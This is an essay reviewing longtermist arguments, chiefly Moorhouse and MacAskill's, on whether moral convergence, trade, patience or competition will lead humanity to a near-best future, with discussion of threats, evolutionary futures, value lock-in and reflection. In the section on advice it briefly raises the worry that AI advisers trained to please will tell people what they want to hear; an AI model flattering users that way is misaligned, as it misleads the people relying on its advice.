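People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw this comparison in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, where they ask whether future people will aim at a near-best future. They doubt that most people will, but are more hopeful that a minority will, and that this minority could get much of what it wants by trading with everyone else.

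### Agreement that is widespread, accurate and motivating

Agreement about values could lead humanity to a near-best future only if most people with power agreed, were right about what makes a future good, and were motivated to bring that future about. If careful thought reliably led people to such agreement, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a wonderful future. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

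The third condition requires a particular kind of motive. Suppose Alice helps the poor, and this is the best thing she can do. She might be so devoted to the poor that she would continue even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and so would switch. Philosophers say that Alice wants the good *de re* in the first case, because she wants something that happens to be good, and *de dicto* in the second, because she wants the good whatever it turns out to be. Alice does the same thing today with either motive, but the difference would matter if the best use of a galaxy were something nobody has thought of, because only the second motive would lead her to look for it.

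MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the second motive has a poor reputation among philosophers, some of whom consider it a fetish. A man who visits a sick friend only because it is the best thing to do seems to care about the wrong thing. But a person can love her friends for their own sake and still want to know what would be best for the rest of the universe.

People with very different moralities agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having, but this may not mean that their moralities are converging, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. If two groups each listed the improvements they want in order of priority, both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending poverty but diverge further down, until one group's ideal future ruled out the other's.

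People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, like the earlier model of value drift. If two people start from the same values and each takes t random steps of one unit, they will typically be about √(2t) units apart, which is 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

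The model assumes that reflection doesn't tend to lead people towards any particular view. If each step also took people a tenth of the way towards one view, they would end up only about 2 units from that view and 3 from one another, however long they kept reflecting. Whether people will converge therefore depends on whether anything moves them towards the same view.

### The dilemma about moral truth

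Moorhouse and MacAskill think we shouldn't expect enough agreement about what is good, whether or not moral realism is true. The moral truth may be too alien to motivate people, and if moral realism is false, there is no such truth for people to converge on when they reflect.

"Will the Future Be Better than the Present?" predicts that the moral truth, if there is one, will strike most people as very strange. Whether people would act on it depends partly on how moral belief is related to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be somewhat averse to stealing, while externalists think someone could believe it and not care. If internalists are right, people may prefer not to learn truths that would move them to act against their own interests. If externalists are right, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before. Many people already seem either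 to avoid learning whether they should give to charity or to believe they should and not give.

This part of the dilemma is weaker when people can act on the moral truth without sacrificing much. Suppose morality required filling distant galaxies with some unfamiliar kind of bliss. People could do this without giving up anything they wanted for themselves, so even a weak motive might be enough. The argument is much stronger if morality requires people to give up things they love, or if others want the same galaxies. It is also unclear how strange the moral truth could be. We look for moral truths by starting from convictions we already have, such as that agony is bad, so we would have some reason to doubt an alleged truth that conflicted with all of them.

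Even if realism is false, ideal reflection could lead everyone to the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it probably wouldn't. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are best. People who aren't utilitarians would have even more to settle, including how to trade off different goods. People would also have to choose a way of reflecting, including how much weight to give to intuition and how much to simplicity. Anti-realists usually doubt that there is an objective fact about which way is correct.

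This makes exact agreement unlikely, but that is a problem only for people with fussy values, which may be less common among anti-realists. MacAskill expects that if there were almost no convergence between different beings, his values after reflection would be closer to common sense and less concerned with the whole cosmos, so he would lose much less from other people's disagreement.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of 2026, Moorhouse describes a person who values roughly what she does now. She is satisfied if her own part of the universe goes well and the rest contains nothing repugnant, so she could reasonably expect a great future without expecting others to share her values. He thinks such positions may be harder to defend than they look but are not "totally doomed".

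### A more optimistic view of human values

Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that human values are similar enough for disagreement to be fairly harmless. He guessed that, judged by his own values, a future shaped by successful bargaining among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by those values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

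Christiano gives several reasons. People tend to judge in a more public-spirited way when they think about the far future than when they think about next week. Most endorse the values they would have after learning and thinking more, and are wary of making hasty values permanent. Those who favour their own family or nation are usually sensitive to fairness, and seldom want that group to have a large share of civilisation's resources. Wanting one group to flourish is also not so different from wanting people in general to flourish. Finally, Christiano cares most about the parts of his values that depend least on accident. He would rather keep values that come from being human than values that come from his childhood, and either of these than values that depend on his current blood sugar. This makes him more sympathetic to values that other humans share.

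Christiano admits that he is generalising mainly from academics and intellectuals. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would think the idea of reflecting on the good is confused, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their ideally reflective selves disturbingly alien. Neither side has evidence from a representative group, and survey answers might not predict what people would do with real power. Even if Christiano is right, a tenfold loss would leave only a tenth of the value he would like to see.

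*Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper that examines Christiano's argument, objects that people who share our values might fail to make the future go well even if they had disproportionate influence. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because so many factors, some still unknown, will affect the result. The objection is fair, but even without a precise probability, we may still have reason to think people are more likely to achieve a good future if they try.

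### Better advice, greater wealth and more patience

Better advice may make people more likely to aim at the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's suggestion that our greatest philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy. Superintelligent AI could find arguments no human would think of, correct factual mistakes and point out errors people would recognise once shown. It could also simulate how someone's views would develop over millions of years of thought, from many starting points.

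But people have to want such advice and be willing to act on it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that after endless reflection she would give the money to strangers, and still buy it. Explanations may not help much either, which Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate by imagining an attempt to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

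The priest's distant descendants did come to care about online privacy, so advice might change people gradually, if not all at once. But gradual change could also be value drift, especially if the advisers were trained to please. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse notes that a skill is much easier to train when there is plenty of uncontroversial evidence about which answers are right, which moral reasoning lacks. He thinks it reasonable to worry that AI systems will tell people what they want to hear.

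Greater wealth might help by exhausting people's selfish wants. A second house usually adds less to someone's life than the first, but saving a second child's life does as much good as saving the first. Suppose a woman with wealth W spends s on herself and gives away the rest, and her satisfaction is

k × ln(s) + (W − s)

She does best by spending k on herself and giving away everything else. If k is $10 million, she gives nothing when she has $10 million, 99 percent when she has $1 billion, and 99.999 percent when she has $1 trillion. On this model, even a person who cares only weakly about others gives away nearly all her wealth once she is rich enough.

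The model fails if any selfish desire is just as hard to satisfy fully. She might want to collect galaxies, see ever more shrines to herself or create as many blissful copies of herself as possible. If an extra dollar spent on such things always mattered slightly more to her than a dollar given away, she would never give anything, however rich she became. Her unselfish spending might also serve a mistaken ideology.

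The amount billionaires donate today gives little support to the optimistic version. According to Forethought, they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that amount. This excludes money they plan to leave to charity, and owning a few billion dollars is very different from owning galaxies. But billionaires can already buy nearly every ordinary comfort, so if wealth alone made people generous, we would expect them to give more.

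Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. People who mainly want to help future generations have more reason to save and invest than people who want to enjoy themselves. Suppose patient people own 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 percent. The patient people would own half of all wealth after about 470 years, and over 99 percent after a thousand.

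Christiano makes a more general version of this argument. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend herself, whatever her ultimate goals. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself, both should begin by acquiring resources. Christiano concludes that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness, contrary to a common assumption. He thinks this effect has not been very strong in the past because animals and humans seldom plan far ahead and because parents don't reliably pass their values on to their children. Both obstacles would disappear if people could build successors that planned well and kept their makers' values.

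Patient people could still be selfish or devoted to a terrible ideology. They also need secure property and a lot of time, so they would be too late if others made the most important decisions within the next century. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that minds with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition during the transition to machine intelligence. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during that period. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle the problem, but he wasn't 90 percent confident.

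### Trade and threats

Christiano thinks that people who try to create good would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 percent of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that those people will be happy.

Suppose altruists produce 1,000 units of value from each unit of resources and everyone else produces one. With 1 percent of the resources, the altruists then produce about 91 percent of the value. But the total is only about 1.1 percent of what it would be if everyone were like them. Christiano's claim is therefore compatible with a future that falls far short of the best possible one.

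Trade could raise that figure. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's money, because most owners care less about the coins than he does. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

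Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way while the minority settled all the other reachable galaxies. The majority would get nearly everything it wanted, and so would the minority, which values resources linearly and would lose only one of about 20 billion galaxies. The minority could be quite small, as long as it had something to offer and the majority cared little about distant galaxies.

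Trade can also help groups that want the same resources. If hedonists and people who value wisdom each controlled half of a galaxy, each group could fill its half with the lives it preferred. But if minds could be 90 percent as blissful as the most blissful minds and 90 percent as wise as the wisest, both groups would do better by filling the whole galaxy with minds of that kind. Such combinations aren't always possible. Two religions that want to devote every star to the worship of different gods would have little to trade, even though their aims are similar. Either might find it easier to make a deal with environmentalists, whose aims are less like its own.

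The hardest case, and the one that matters most to a total utilitarian, is when many groups have linear values and each wants the universe for something different. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one in N people has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. That would be about 1 percent of the people competing for distant galaxies if N is 1,000, and about 10 percent if N is 100. If the rest won't give up their shares, trade can't help the altruists much.

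Trade could also make the future worse by enabling extortion. Suppose Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. The animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat, but if he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. People with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

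Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future. Suppose this uses 1 percent of all resources, and each unit of those resources does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The harm then slightly outweighs all the good from the other 99 percent. The table shows when Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to produce a mostly-great future. It distinguishes between adding good and bad together before applying a limit and applying the limit to each separately.

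| View of value | Some people carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, counted jointly, bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, counted jointly, bad weighs much more than good | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit | Unlikely, except perhaps if bad doesn't weigh much more and the view's aims fit well with other people's | Unlikely, unless the view's aims fit well with other people's |

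The third row seems too optimistic about a world without threats. On the views in that row, one star's worth of misery could keep a vast civilisation from being mostly-great, and misery can arise without threats, as it does on factory farms. People who cared about that misery would have to trade with others to end nearly every practice that caused it.

Superintelligent AI might make trade easier by finding good deals and enforcing contracts, but it is unclear whether it could prevent threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They also note that there is little public research on threats, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

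The terms of any deal would depend on when people made it and how much power each side had. People who want only a comfortable life might accept a modest share of the universe today, but they may start to want galaxies once they have comfort. If power were concentrated in a few hands, the people with the right values might have nothing to trade. A majority could also ban something that a minority valued enormously.

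### MacAskill's estimate

These arguments have made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent, after studying them more closely. The essay gives no calculation for these figures, but it says that partial agreement combined with trade seems more realistic than general agreement, so the possibility of trade probably accounts for much of the increase.

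An expected value of 7 percent could mean a 7 percent chance of the best future and a 93 percent chance of one worth nothing, or a certainty that humanity will achieve 7 percent of the best future's value. In the first case, people should try to change which future happens, while in the second they should look for ways to improve a future they can already foresee. MacAskill's range doesn't show which case is closer to his view.

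Moorhouse and MacAskill use a rough calculation to argue that someone who doubts that others will ever share her values should not therefore seek power for herself. Suppose she now has a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold. If nobody converges, this might gain her about a millionth of the value she could achieve with complete control. If people do converge and the surviving future is worth 10 percent of the best, she could gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. They think a lifetime's work could raise it by more than that. The comparison holds only if she has a fair chance of living in a world where people converge, but it gives her some reason to act as though she does.

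### If nobody aims at the good

Self-interest cannot be relied on to create a good future, though it could do so unintentionally, as merchants made the world richer by pursuing profit. Trade benefits both buyer and seller, but people who pursue only their own interests have no reason to create strangers who would be happy, and they may benefit from creating servants who are unhappy. Self-interest may also fail to produce the best experiences, because these might require minds so unlike ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person. People will want knowledge and other good things as means to their ends, but they will pursue less of them than if they wanted as much as possible, just as someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants as many books as possible.

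It is also possible that nobody will choose the future, and that competition will instead take it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". His historical example is agriculture, which spread without anyone deciding that humanity should live that way. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

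In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that past evolution gives us little reason to trust competition. Evolution produced conscious and intelligent beings, but we would see a history of success even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, because no one would be alive on those planets to notice. Even if evolution reliably produced minds like ours, conditions could change so that it no longer favoured them.

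Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In one, uploaded minds save money by hiring specialised programs to do their arithmetic, speak for them and make their decisions. Those who outsource more outcompete the rest, until the economy is full of sophisticated machinery but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious, but those who do nothing but dull, repetitive work outcompete those who still make time for love, jokes and music.

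These outcomes seem remote because people today have much more than they need to survive. Bostrom says this is because people don't want as many descendants as possible and human children take years to grow up, but technology could change both. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. A population that doubled every day would grow more than a thousandfold in ten days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall towards subsistence.

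Play and art might survive if they helped minds show off their abilities, much as peacocks show off with their tails. But uploads needn't attract mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might give better evidence of its abilities than a poem would. Even if minds that enjoyed life survived on a shrinking share of the universe, Bostrom would consider the lost opportunity a disaster.

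### Whether good values can compete

In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith considers whether good values would lose even if AI systems worked faithfully for the people who held them. He notes that competition sometimes hurts everyone, as when two countries spend heavily on weapons though both would prefer smaller arsenals. Better ways of making binding agreements could solve this problem. But in other cases one side gains because of what it values, so it has no reason to make such an agreement.

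Christiano's argument about patience assumes that good people can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. A utilitarian and someone who wants only paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. Carlsmith's counterexample is "locusts", agents who just want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, which on a billion-year journey would mean arriving about ten million years earlier. The utilitarian couldn't copy this without destroying the resources she wanted to use, and she couldn't persuade the locust to stop, because it wants to burn galaxies.

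Good people may also be at a disadvantage because they spend resources on protecting fragile human bodies, stop to think while others act, or refuse to lie or use slaves. Carlsmith doubts that a century of success for liberal societies is much evidence about which of all possible political systems is the most competitive.

One commenter on the talk argues that Carlsmith is too pessimistic about locusts. The commenter thinks there is roughly an 80 percent chance that defence will have the advantage in space, so leaving locusts unrestrained would lose only about 20 percent of the value in expectation. This seems a reasonable way to estimate losses from conquest, but people can defend only places they have already reached, and locusts might reach most galaxies first. The commenter also notes that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect.

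Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might contain some good. The locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and compete with one another, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. He still thinks unrestrained competition could be so bad that the best futures would require restraining it.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a large advantage for defence. A defensive advantage protected some hunter-gatherers on remote islands until farmers learned to reach them by ship. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as their joint absence. For example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance of no world government, a 50 percent chance of no strong cooperation in that case, and a 50 percent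 chance of no defensive advantage if both are absent. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could control evolution. He means a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. A singleton could, for example, tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoyed life. If only one country did this, less scrupulous rivals would outcompete it. Bostrom's argument is convincing if such rivals could take that country's resources. If defence were strong enough, the country could survive, though its rivals might still claim the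 unclaimed parts of the universe first.

### Lock-in and time to reflect

Measures that stop harmful competition could also stop moral progress. Assadi explains how advanced AI might keep a civilisation's values fixed indefinitely. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but AI systems need not age. Engineers could store detailed information about a set of values, correct copying errors, and reset any system whose goals had drifted. Longer human lives could have a similar effect by keeping the same leaders in power.

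A world government would make this more dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that no outside world would remain to show people a better way to live. Deliberate efforts to restrain competition are also less likely to succeed the more competition controls history.

Locking in a good decision, such as a ban on slavery, could protect people for millions of years. But a society might also lock in its mistakes, and if Williams is right that every society has probably made some terrible ones, ours is unlikely to be ready to make permanent decisions. This is the main argument for a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, such as dividing up the galaxies or fixing the values of powerful AI systems. Even 10,000 years of reflection would take only a hundred-thousandth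 of the billion years for which the Earth should remain habitable.

Reflection could add much more expected value than it loses by making survival less likely. Suppose that, without further reflection, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and would achieve 5 percent of the best feasible value if it did, so the expected value is 4 percent. If reflection doubled what survivors achieved, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of survival stayed above 40 percent. The case is strongest for realists, who think reflection can discover the truth. Anti-realists also have reason to want time to correct factual mistakes and find out what they care about, but their values might diverge as they think, as in the random walk. Some agreements might then be easier to reach early, before people become rich enough to want whole galaxies.

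A society that wants to reflect also has to keep others from acting first, so it needs the power to enforce a delay. It could try to restrict only irreversible acts, while letting people experiment and argue as freely as possible. But even this limited power might be hard to give up, and people who enjoyed it could keep finding reasons for more reflection.

They would also disagree about how much reflection should be allowed to change. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must keep recognisably human values, with the view that it must be radically different from the present. He thinks the two sides may be able to compromise. The first side would be content with a process of reflection that could reach only conclusions present humans found comfortable, but the second would regard that limit as a form of lock-in.

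Participants in the thread also debated whether to pause AI development to gain time for moral thinking. One argued for pausing as soon as possible, so that people could study how to make AI systems better at philosophy and persuade companies to consider building systems that want to do good, whatever good turns out to be. Another tentatively replied that an international pause might be ten times more useful in about two years, when AI could help much more with such questions, but supported efforts to make a pause possible. The later pause would be better if the most important choices remained open until then. The first participant worried that many opportunities to improve the future come early in the transition to advanced AI and would be gone before a later pause began.
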